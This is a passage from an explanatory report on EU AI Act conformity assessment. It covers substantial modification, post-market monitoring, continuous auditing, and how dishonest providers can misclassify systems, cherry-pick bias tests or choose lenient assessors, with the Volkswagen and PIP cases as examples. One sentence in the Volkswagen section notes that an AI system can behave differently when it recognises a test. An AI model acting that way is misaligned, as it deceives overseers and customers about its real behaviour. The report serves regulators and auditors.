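EN 18286 is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but researchers have studied older management standards for decades. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, using a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

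Potoski and Prakash (2005) found better results for ISO 14001, the corresponding standard for environmental management. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, they analysed over 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers adjusted for past emissions, past compliance and the fact that facilities choose whether to seek certification.

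Case studies are less encouraging. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the implementation was ceremonial. The organisations had adopted the standard because of outside pressure and often did what was necessary to look compliant. An organisation can therefore hold a certificate while its habits stay largely unchanged, though nine cases are too few to establish how common this is.

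These findings are compatible, because certification can improve the average while doing nothing at many of the companies that have it. Well-run companies may also be more likely to seek certification, which is hard to rule out even though both statistical studies tried to allow for it. The most relevant result for AI may be that a general quality standard had much weaker effects on injuries than on business. Article 17 is more specific about risks than ISO 9001, so it might do better. To find out, researchers would need an independent measure of harm from AI systems, comparable to the emissions data on factories.

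### What compliance checkers leave out

A small provider that can't afford a consultant may use an online compliance checker, where it typically answers questions about its AI system and gets a list of the legal duties that apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* examined 12 of these tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, and recorded which of 18 articles each tool covered.

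Ten of the 12 tools covered prohibited practices, and ten covered the rules on which systems are high-risk. Only six covered AI literacy, six covered the general list of provider obligations in Article 16, and three covered registration. The 18 articles didn't include Article 17, which requires a quality management system, so the study doesn't show how many tools explain this most demanding organisational duty. Article 16 mentions the duty, but a tool can list it without explaining it.

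The study suggests that questions about a system are easier to build into a checker than provisions that require evidence about an organisation. This is plausible but explains only part of the pattern. Articles 9 to 15, which mostly concern the system and its development, each appeared in only four or five tools, so organisational duties did not consistently have lower coverage. Registration had the lowest coverage of the organisational duties examined, even though a tool could cover it with one question.

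The researchers also collected 48 reports by running six scenarios, including a provider of CV-screening software, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires. Only three of the eight mentioned AI literacy in their reports, and only four determined the user's role. Organisational duties depend on that role, because the firm that sells the CV-screening software needs a quality management system under Article 17 and the employer who uses it does not. An employer could spend months building one unnecessarily, or a provider could assume that its customers are responsible.

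Even when the reports identified a duty, they usually did not explain how to fulfil it. The researchers found 220 sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need", of which 168 gave no practical instruction. For example, a provider might learn that it has to report serious incidents, but not that someone should be responsible for reading complaints.

None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Two of them do not rely entirely on those answers, because one analyses the model's documentation and the other analyses its benchmark results. Such tools can detect that a document is missing, but a provider still has to ask its engineers and check their records to find out whether they follow the quality manual.

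## Does the assessment still hold when the system changes?

The provider of the ranking tool assesses it before release and may then change it every month. Employers may also change its settings or use it for new purposes. Some of these changes require a new conformity assessment, but the legal test is so general that providers and auditors will often disagree about which ones.

### Substantial modification

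Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification. The July 2026 amendment did not change either provision.

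Recital 128 sets a lower threshold than Article 3(23). As quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), the recital counts a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, for example a change of operating system. Under Article 3(23), the change must actually affect compliance. A provider often can't tell whether it does without repeating much of the assessment, so the recital's wording is easier to apply, but it would also catch many harmless updates.

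A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning ahead. Suppose it committed in the technical documentation to retrain the ranking tool every month and to release a new version only if its rankings matched those of experienced recruiters in at least 85% of cases and the selection rates of men and women differed by no more than 5 percentage points. A version within these limits is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) expressly exempts such changes for systems that continue to learn after release, and Article 3(23) has a similar effect for other systems because it excludes foreseen changes. An auditor who examines an update in 2031 therefore needs the documentation from 2028.

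CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, cites the Commission's guide to product law, under which manufacturers doing a new assessment don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect.

Under Article 25, a person or company other than the provider that substantially modifies a system becomes the provider of the modified system. The same happens to anyone who gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. The original provider usually has to help the new one. Under the July 2026 amendment, an original provider that refuses can be fined, but only once Article 25 applies, which is from December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I products. CERRE finds no direct duty on the new provider to tell the original one about the change.

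It can also be unclear whether someone has become a provider. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general chatbot for all its staff, and the HR department starts using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, while still ranking them by hand. If this counts as a high-risk purpose, the company needs a conformity assessment for a system that has never had one.

### Seven changes to the ranking tool

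Suppose the ranking tool runs on a supplier's language model, which the provider fine-tunes on past applications. The tool also searches a collection of successful employees' profiles. The table shows how the legal test applies to seven changes.

| Change | Does behaviour change? | Is a new assessment clearly due? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Usually, and perhaps more for some groups than others | No; it depends on the effect and on any limits fixed in advance |
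| The provider rewrites the prompt | Possibly a lot, although the model is the same | No, unless the new prompt changes the purpose |
| The employer rebuilds the collection of profiles | Probably | No; it depends on the effect |
| The supplier replaces the language model without notice | Probably | No, and the provider may not know about it |
| The employer uses the unchanged tool in a new labour market | Each CV gets the same score, but the error rate may change | Only if the new market is outside the intended purpose |
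| The employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings menu | The scores stay the same, but more people reach the shortlist | No; it depends on the effect |
| The employer uses the tool for promotions and adds staff data and video analysis | Yes | Very probably |

In the last case, from CERRE, a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then feeds it performance reviews and attendance data to evaluate existing staff, and adds a feature that judges candidates from videos. The purpose, data and functions all change. In CERRE's variations on the example, where only one thing changes, such as the training data or the scoring weights, it is uncertain whether the assessment still holds.

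Paul and Nandy are more definite about rebuilt document collections. In their example, the credit chatbot's rate of invented facts rose from 4% to 9%, but they conclude that no new assessment is due because the model's parameters are the same. This is doubtful, since Article 3(23) covers any change to an AI *system*, and the collection is arguably part of the system. If the provider had stated an error rate of 4% in the instructions for use, a rate of 9% would make those instructions wrong. The example is better evidence of the practical risk that nobody will measure the error rate after a rebuild.

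Their compliance software monitors the outputs, the document collection, the prompts and any add-on modules for the model, and tests monthly for unexpected new abilities. Depending on what it detects, it repeats the robustness tests within four hours, adds a human review within 48 hours, or calls for a full new assessment.

A supplier's update is the hardest change to notice. If the tool reaches the language model over the internet, the supplier can replace the model overnight, and the tool may then rank the same CVs differently. Unlike a deliberate swap during an audit, this needn't involve deception. The provider can use the written agreement required by Article 25(4) to require the supplier to announce updates or keep the old version available. It can also submit the same test CVs every day and investigate if the scores change.

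Whether the assessment still holds in the new labour market depends on the intended purpose the provider documented before release, which includes the "specific context and conditions of use". An employer who uses the tool to hire nurses in Poland has changed the purpose if the provider specified retail jobs in Ireland, but not if the provider wrote only "ranking job applicants". CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the initial assessment, and that this choice determines who must reassess later. But a broad purpose requires training data that represents all the applicants it covers.

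A recession can also change who applies and which skills matter while the tool stays the same. Such a change does not count as a modification, however many errors it causes. The provider must still keep the tool compliant, but the rules on modification give nobody a reason to check whether it still complies.

### Small updates and connected systems

If each monthly retraining lowers the tool's agreement with recruiters by half a percentage point, no single update looks important, but agreement falls from 87% to 81% in a year. To notice this, the provider has to compare each version with the one it originally assessed, not with last month's.

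CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series, and such companies benefit from lenient rules on updates. The argument still has some merit, because a provider that has found a way to reduce the tool's errors on foreign diplomas might delay the update if releasing it meant a new assessment.

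An update that is harmless in one AI system can also cause problems in another that relies on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to raise the alarm if patients deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses the first system's risk score to set its alarm threshold. The provider of the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients, as planned in its original assessment, and the scores shift. The alarm system may now work less well, although nobody has changed it and neither provider has clearly made a substantial modification.

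Providers often test new versions on a random share of users. CERRE points out that for a high-risk system already on the market, this could count either as development or as the release of a modified system. Article 60 allows tests of high-risk systems in real conditions, but requires safeguards such as a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A provider that sends one in ten applicants to a new version without telling them has not obtained that consent.

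A system released before the high-risk rules apply becomes subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The wording of this condition contains no exemption for planned changes, and it is unclear whether retraining alone changes a design.

Official guidance could settle some of these cases. Medical device regulators have published a flowchart and examples of significant and insignificant software changes, and CERRE proposes similar lists for AI. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. By then, the Commission had published draft guidelines on the separate question of which systems are high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

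### Monitoring and incident reports

Post-market monitoring should catch some of what the rules on modification miss, because the duty applies whether or not anyone changes the system. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, and evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements. The provider must base this monitoring on the plan in its technical documentation.

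The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The July amendment dropped that requirement. The European Parliament and Council explain that providers need the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

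This change makes auditing harder. If one provider measures its ranking tool's errors every week and another counts customer complaints once a year, an authority can't easily compare the two. With a mandatory list of contents, the authority could at least have checked both against a common minimum.

Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents. If the AI Office supervises the system, they report to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's member state. But incident numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions the system made and who did the work when it was switched off.

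deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, shows how a falling number of incidents can mislead. Suppose the ranking tool deteriorates until it fails on 8% of applications, while recruiters reading CVs by hand fail on 1%, at an extra cost equivalent to 0.1 failures per application. Over 1,000 applications, switching to the recruiters prevents 70 failures but costs the equivalent of 100, so the total loss rises by 30. An authority that counts only system failures would see an improvement. The calculation assumes that wages and wrongful rejections can be expressed in the same unit, which the applicants might dispute.

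### Is it still the same system?

A declaration of conformity refers to a particular system, so it can hardly remain valid once that system has become a different one. Ferrario argues that the Act's rules on change therefore imply an answer to the old philosophical question of when a changing thing remains the same thing. The classic example is a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one. Comparing parts doesn't help much with software, because engineers may rewrite every line of code while the system keeps doing the same job.

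Ferrario instead builds on a theory by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who identify artefacts by their function and context. In this account, an AI system has a technical function F, such as ranking applicants. It has a trustworthiness profile P, which lists the commitments it should fulfil, such as accuracy and fairness. It also has a trustworthiness level L, a score for how well it currently fulfils them. It remains the same system between times t₁ and t₂ if and only if:

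F(t₁) = F(t₂), P(t₁) = P(t₂) and L(t₁) = L(t₂)

Ferrario suggests dividing the level into only a few steps, such as high, medium and low, so that small fluctuations don't matter. The provider should consider a new assessment when the system moves from one step to another.

One of Ferrario's cases is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that the system is still the same. Under Ferrario's criterion, it is a different system unless the provider planned the changes in advance, because the new constraints and explanations alter its profile. The original certificate would then no longer cover the system the hospital uses.

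The provider has also licensed the system to other hospitals, which may not have received the same changes. Ferrario points out that the Act has no rule for when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. Some product laws have similar rules, but none covers systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III. If one employer's copy of the ranking tool discriminates, an authority must decide whether to order corrections to copies with different settings, or to a version that a reseller offers under another name. Ferrario would compare the function, profile and level of the two copies, and apply evidence about one to the other only if all three match.

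The fixed steps solve the problem of gradual decline. If the boundary between high and medium is at 85% agreement with recruiters, the tool that loses half a point each month crosses it in the fifth month. But a single score fits the Act badly, because Ferrario would tolerate a temporary fall in one quality if the others remained high, whereas under the Act excellent accuracy cannot make up for inadequate cybersecurity. The criterion also implies that a system becomes a new one when it improves from medium to high, so a provider could lose its certificate by making the system safer.

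### Continuous auditing

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is a technical specification for checking conformity through regular automated measurement. ETSI is one of the three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that the method treats change as normal and collects evidence from the system in operation. An organisation first specifies the requirements the system must meet, then derives risks, metrics and thresholds from them, and sets up recurring measurements.

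For the ranking tool, the steps might look like this:

1. **Requirement:** the tool must be appropriately accurate for all applicants.
2. **Risk:** it rejects qualified people with foreign diplomas.
3. **Metric:** the share of these applicants whom recruiters would shortlist but the tool rejects.
4. **Threshold:** 10%.
5. **Measurement:** software calculates the share every week and after every update, using a statistical test that allows for repeated checks.
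6. **Evidence:** the software stores each result with the date and version, and alerts the provider and the auditor if the share exceeds the threshold.

ETSI (2026) presents the specification as support for post-market monitoring and expects it to help providers and auditors detect non-conformity in real time. The main advantage is that nobody has to know about a change for monitoring to pick it up. A silent model update, a rebuilt collection of profiles or a new labour market could show up in the weekly figure, if the organisation has chosen a metric that these changes affect.

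The specification doesn't replace the legal procedure. Paul and Nandy note that it is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. They add that it defines no triggers specific to language models. When the weekly figure rises, the provider still has to decide whether it has made a substantial modification.

### A failure rate with an expiry date

deVadoss would change what the provider claims. Instead of declaring that a system conforms, the provider would state how often a fixed version fails, under which conditions, with what confidence and for how long. The main quantities are:

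- **Configuration (a):** the exact model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, identified by a digital fingerprint.
- **Declared mixture (q̂):** the share of the system's work that falls into each context.
- **Threshold (τ):** the failure rate that the system must stay below.
- **Certification level (α):** the highest accepted chance that a system at or above the threshold passes the audit.
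- **Monitoring level (β):** the accepted chance of a false alarm during use.
- **Horizon (H):** the number of cases after which the claim expires.
- **Fallback:** what replaces the system after an alarm, a change of configuration or the expiry of the claim.

If the system fails with probability p_c in context c, the provider claims that:

Σ q̂_c × p_c < τ

Suppose the ranking tool fails on 1% of applications for retail jobs and 10% of those for nursing jobs. If 90% of applications are for retail jobs and the rest are for nursing jobs, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

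An auditor who doesn't know these rates tests 400 randomly chosen applications, with a threshold of 5% and a certification level of 2.5%. The tool passes if it makes at most 11 mistakes. The limit is lower than 20, which is 5% of 400, because a tool with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would make 20 or fewer mistakes more than half the time. It would make 11 or fewer only about 2% of the time. The ranking tool, at 1.9%, has roughly a nine in ten chance of passing. If it passes, the provider can claim a failure rate below 5% for this version and this mixture for, say, the next 10,000 applications.

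If an employer in a new labour market receives equal numbers of retail and nursing applications, the failure rate rises to 5.5%, even though the software is the same. The employer can't rely on the claim because it doesn't cover this mix of applications. Under the Act, the same change might not affect the original declaration.

deVadoss counts any change of configuration as a substantial modification, so a new prompt or model version would automatically end the claim. This removes the uncertainty about retraining and supplier updates, but it treats trivial changes the same as important ones, so correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would require a new audit.

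deVadoss writes that the Act sets no expiry date. This is true of a provider's own declaration, but Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. Four years is still a long time for a tool that changes every month.

### Costs, tolerated rates and the provider's data

If the provider changes the prompt every month, it needs 12 audits a year, and someone has to judge 400 applications for each one, or 4,800 in total. Many acceptable versions would also fail. A tool with a true failure rate of 4% is within the 5% limit but has only a 12% chance of passing the audit.

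Repeated audits also give unacceptable versions more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 audits, with the unacceptable versions exactly at the threshold. When every audit had the same 5% error allowance, at least one unacceptable version passed in 23% of sequences. Halving the allowance after each audit reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of acceptable versions passed. A third method uses up part of an allowance that grows again with each certification. It approved 92% of acceptable versions and kept the proportion of wrong certificates low, but 34% of sequences still contained at least one wrong certificate.

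Protecting small groups requires even larger samples. Suppose 2% of applicants hold foreign diplomas, and the tool fails on 15% of them but only 2% of everyone else. According to deVadoss's calculations, the tool would still pass a 400-case audit 80% of the time. To show reliably that such a group's failure rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 312 of its members, and an ordinary random sample would have to include about 15,600 applications to find that many. An auditor who can identify these applicants in advance could select them directly and review far fewer applications.

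Continuous auditing can be cheaper because software does the measuring, but only if the software can get the correct answers automatically. In the diploma example, recruiters would have to read the CVs every week to determine whom they would have shortlisted.

deVadoss lets the regulator set the certification level and choose which groups need separate guarantees, but does not specify who decides how many failures are acceptable. If the provider decides, it can set a lenient threshold that makes the audit easy to pass. If a standards committee sets one threshold for all ranking tools, it may suit hiring for shop jobs but allow far too many failures in hiring surgeons. Some duties also don't fit a tolerated failure rate. An employer that unlawfully rejects an applicant because of her religion can't defend itself by pointing out that this happens in fewer than 5% of cases.

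Both methods depend on data that the provider and its customers usually hold. A provider can choose which errors to count, or declare a mixture of cases with too many easy ones. deVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the difference between the declared mixture and the real one. In a simulation without the penalty, deployers chose favourable mixtures, and deployers whose true failure rate was too high still got a certificate 46% of the time. A strong penalty reduced this to 0.2%.

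These results come from invented data, not from real AI systems. The penalty requires an authority to see the real mixture, for example through the records of a cloud platform or app store. If the ranking tool runs on the employer's own servers, the authority has to get the records from the employer or the provider. Someone independent must also judge which decisions were failures, because a provider that judges its own decisions can pass any audit by not counting its failures.

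## How can a dishonest provider avoid or mislead a conformity assessment?

The provider of the ranking tool decides whether the high-risk rules apply, carries out the assessment, writes the documentation and signs the declaration. At any of these steps, a dishonest provider can deliberately introduce the errors that an honest one could make by accident.

Annex VI, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, assigns every step of internal control to the provider. This means trusting the provider to act in good faith, which has practical reasons. The provider knows the system best, outside assessors are scarce, and an authority can still check later and hold the signatory responsible. This approach works tolerably well for a product like a toaster, because a dangerous one will eventually shock a user. It works less well when a provider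 skips a bias examination, because the tool may look the same without it.

The main kinds of evasion each have a legal safeguard:

| Kind of evasion | Legal safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a purpose outside the high-risk list | Authorities can judge the purpose from all the provider's materials, including advertising | The system appears in no register |
| Claiming the Article 6(3) exemption | Registration, written reasons, reclassification and fines | Authorities see the reasons only if they ask |
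| Marking a system without assessing it | The provider must produce the declaration and documentation on request | The marking looks the same either way |
| Selective or false documentation | Fines for misleading information | An omitted test leaves no gap in the file |
| Seeking a lenient assessor | Notified bodies tell each other about refusals | The provider chooses and pays the body |
| Selling from outside the EU | The Act covers foreign providers, and systems whose output people use in the EU | Fines are hard to collect abroad |
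| Use by a deployer for a purpose never assessed | The deployer takes on the provider's duties | Someone has to discover the use |

### Declaring the system out of scope

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* defines as the use described in the provider's information and documentation. A provider could therefore describe a tool that ranks job applicants as software for organising documents, while its sales staff tell employers that it finds the best applicants.

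According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines don't let a provider avoid assessment by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. They also require any exclusion to be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as effectively presuming that a broadly marketed, multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly ruled them out.

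Splitting the tool into a CV reader, a scorer and a sorter wouldn't help the provider either. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) explains that the draft treats several connected systems as one if their outputs influence the decision. Freshfields describes a narrow exception for separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work. These rules help an authority that has the provider's brochures and contracts, but a promise made in a sales call may leave no record.

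A provider might also claim that its product isn't AI. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the Act doesn't cover systems that follow rules written entirely by people, but expects disputes about the boundary. For example, a tool might give applicants three points for each year of experience and five for a degree. The tool is probably outside the Act if a manager chose those numbers, but probably covered if software learned them from past hiring decisions. Both versions would give the same CV the same score, so only development records can show which one the provider is selling.

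### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk. European Commission's *Article 6* gives four grounds, any one of which can be enough. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
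- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The ranking tool almost certainly profiles applicants, because it processes their personal data to predict how well they would do the job. To claim the exemption, its provider would have to misdescribe the tool, for instance as a program that only sorts CVs by job category.

The provider must still register the system, but the July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council removed two items from the public entry: the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available. A journalist can still see which of the four grounds a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks that ground applies.

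If an authority doubts the claim, it can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified its system to circumvent the rules. The authority must establish that motive to impose the second fine. Since the four grounds are vague, a provider that misclassified its system on purpose may plausibly call it a misunderstanding, correct the classification by the deadline and avoid the second fine.

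Article 80 deals only with providers that claim the exemption. A provider that denies that its system belongs in Annex III at all doesn't register, so an authority won't find the system in the database and has less evidence than if the provider had claimed the exemption. The authority can still act under its general powers if it learns about the system some other way.

### The new definition of a safety component

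For AI in products, the July amendment gave the provider's declared purpose more weight. An AI component now fulfils a "safety function" if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The recitals specify that the provider determines this purpose.

A provider of software that controls how fast a lift's doors close could declare that its purpose is to shorten waiting times, which isn't a safety function. But the amended Act also covers any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose, and if this software fails, the doors may close on a passenger. An inspector should therefore ask what happens when the software fails before reading the provider's stated purpose. A weakness remains because the provider makes the first analysis of possible failures, and an authority may see it only after an accident.

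### New York's experience with self-classification

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description.

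Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit. The others may have used no covered tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or broken the law. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which of these explains a missing audit.

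The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. So an authority with poor methods can make compliance look much better than it is.

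The AI Act is stricter than New York's law. It requires providers that claim the exemption to register, and its maximum fines are far above New York's $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. But rejected applicants in Europe will find it as hard as those in New York to learn that software ranked them, so European authorities shouldn't expect many complaints either.

### False markings and selective files

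A provider can put the CE marking on the ranking tool without assessing anything. When a notified body has taken part, a buyer can look up its number and ask it whether the certificate is genuine. Most Annex III systems have no such number, so a buyer can only ask for the declaration of conformity and look for the system in the EU database, and a dishonest provider can supply both the declaration and the entry. An authority can also demand the technical documentation, which takes more effort to invent.

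False or undeserved markings are fairly common on ordinary products. In December 2017, the European Commission reported that as many as 32% of inspected toys and 58% of inspected electronics failed to meet EU requirements on safety or consumer information. All these products were on sale under a similar system of manufacturers' declarations. The figures are old, and they include missing labels and honest mistakes. They also overstate the problem in the market as a whole because inspectors look for suspicious products.

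Documentation can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose the ranking tool shortlists 30% of men and 22% of women, a gap of 8 percentage points. The provider tests it on 400 men and 400 women, and has a chance of about 5% of measuring a gap of 3 points or less. If it repeats the test on 20 different samples, the chance of at least one such result is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A provider can run 20 tests, put the most flattering result in the file and leave out the other 19. The calculation in the report is right, the sample is real and the engineer who signed it may know nothing about the other tests. An inspector who reads only the report will find no error, so inspectors also need to ask how many tests the provider ran and who decided which ones to keep.

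artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for a provider that gives a notified body or authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. "Incomplete" arguably covers the 19 missing tests, but only if the request was broad enough to include them.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen misled regulators with real emissions measurements. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars used their full emission controls during the test, but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

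Regulators could examine the exhaust in the laboratory and the documents Volkswagen had submitted, but they couldn't see what the software did and weren't measuring the cars in traffic. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had met it in the laboratory.

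Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million cars worldwide that detected emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. Californian and US federal regulators pressed the company for an explanation for more than a year before it admitted the deception in September 2015. In January 2017, it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. An AI system can likewise give different answers when it recognises a test, and even an honest test report would then not describe how the system behaves for customers.

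The discovery came from measuring the product under conditions that the manufacturer hadn't chosen. It took about seven years from the first sales, even though the pollutant is easy to measure and everyone agrees on the legal limit. Fairness in hiring isn't easy to measure, and there is no agreed legal limit for it.

### Choosing a lenient assessor

Under Article 43, a provider that needs a notified body can usually choose any of them, and it pays for the assessment. A strict body may therefore lose customers to a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers then had auditors assigned to some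 plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these plants polluted less.

Under the AI Act, the provider still chooses and pays the notified body that assesses it. Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, the provider must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must inform each other about certificates they have refused. These rules make it harder to try one body after another with the same file, but a provider can still ask colleagues in the industry which body is easiest to satisfy and apply there first.

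Even a well-intentioned assessment body may see only what the manufacturer shows it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality management system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, but never inspected business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

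A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown what PIP was buying. In February 2017, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15) that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It must, however, take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply. The ruling concerned the medical-device directive then in force, which presumed, much as the AI Act does, that an assessor may trust the manufacturer until it has a reason not to.

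A fraud that produces no such reason can therefore continue for years. The EU's newer medical-device regulation requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't say that any must be unannounced. An AI provider's equivalent of PIP's invoices might be bills for training data or computing time, which an assessor could compare with the data sets and training runs in the technical documentation.

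### Foreign sellers and unassessed uses

A provider can't escape the Act by moving abroad. The Act applies to every system sold in the EU and, as Hermanns and colleagues explain, to systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. Legislators added the second rule to prevent circumvention. If an employer in Lyon hires a recruitment agency outside the EU, and the agency sends back a shortlist made with the ranking tool, the tool must comply.

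An inspector in Lyon would find only an email with ten names. Hermanns and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether a result came from an AI system or a person. The best evidence may be the contract between the employer and the agency, or the agency's price, since €200 is too little to pay people to read 5,000 CVs. An authority that proves the breach may still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU, and it would enforce a ban on the tool mostly through the tool's European customers.

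Deployers can also create a high-risk system that nobody has assessed, by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. Wilson Sonsini notes that, under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose doesn't automatically include reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider that consistently excludes recruitment therefore has no high-risk system, even if it can guess that some customers will ignore the exclusion. An employer that ignores it takes on the provider's duties, probably without knowing it.

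This arrangement is fair to an honest provider, which can't supervise every customer, but a dishonest one can exclude recruitment in writing and deliberately avoid learning who is buying. To tell them apart, an authority could check whether the provider offers connections to recruitment software, trains its support staff to answer questions about ranking CVs, or has ever closed an account for prohibited use.

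### When documents replace safety

All these methods let a provider look compliant without doing the work. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* models why this can be profitable even without forged documents. The provider chooses its auditability t, which makes it easier for others to find evidence of harm, and its mitigation e, which makes the system safer. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system (m). The probabilities of harm (q) and of usable evidence (p) are:

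q = θ − e

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

Here θ is the risk without mitigation, while α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring contribute to detection. The provider's expected penalty is:

λF × q × (p + Δ)

λF is the scale of the penalty, and Δ is detection by someone independent, such as an authority with its own access. Auditability costs money and also helps others to catch the provider, so it provides only the minimum that customers or the law require. It then reduces risk only as far as the expected penalty makes this worthwhile. The deployer monitors less if changing supplier is expensive, because it could do little with the evidence.

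The paper works through an example in which the chance of harm is 60% without mitigation:

| Setting | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Changing supplier is expensive; no independent detection | 0.23 | 37% |
| Changing supplier is easier; no independent detection | 0.33 | 27% |
| Changing supplier is easier; strong independent detection | 0.60 | 0% |

In the example, independent detection removes the remaining harm even if deployers stay locked in. The required value of Δ is about 0.42, compared with 1 in the table.

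Documentation can reduce the chance of harm in this model. In the first setting, doubling the required auditability from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers that chance from 37% to about 25%, according to the same equations. But this assumes that the documents help someone find problems. If they are false or empty, so that α is zero, the chance of harm rises to about 51%. Requiring more documentation may therefore do very little to reduce harm if nobody checks it.

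The figures are illustrative, not estimates for real companies. The model has one provider and one round, so it leaves out the reputation a company builds over time. According to the paper, third-party audits can also become a ceremony that benefits both sides, in which case they add little to Δ. TÜV Rheinland's eight announced visits to PIP look like an example.

### Do the fines deter?

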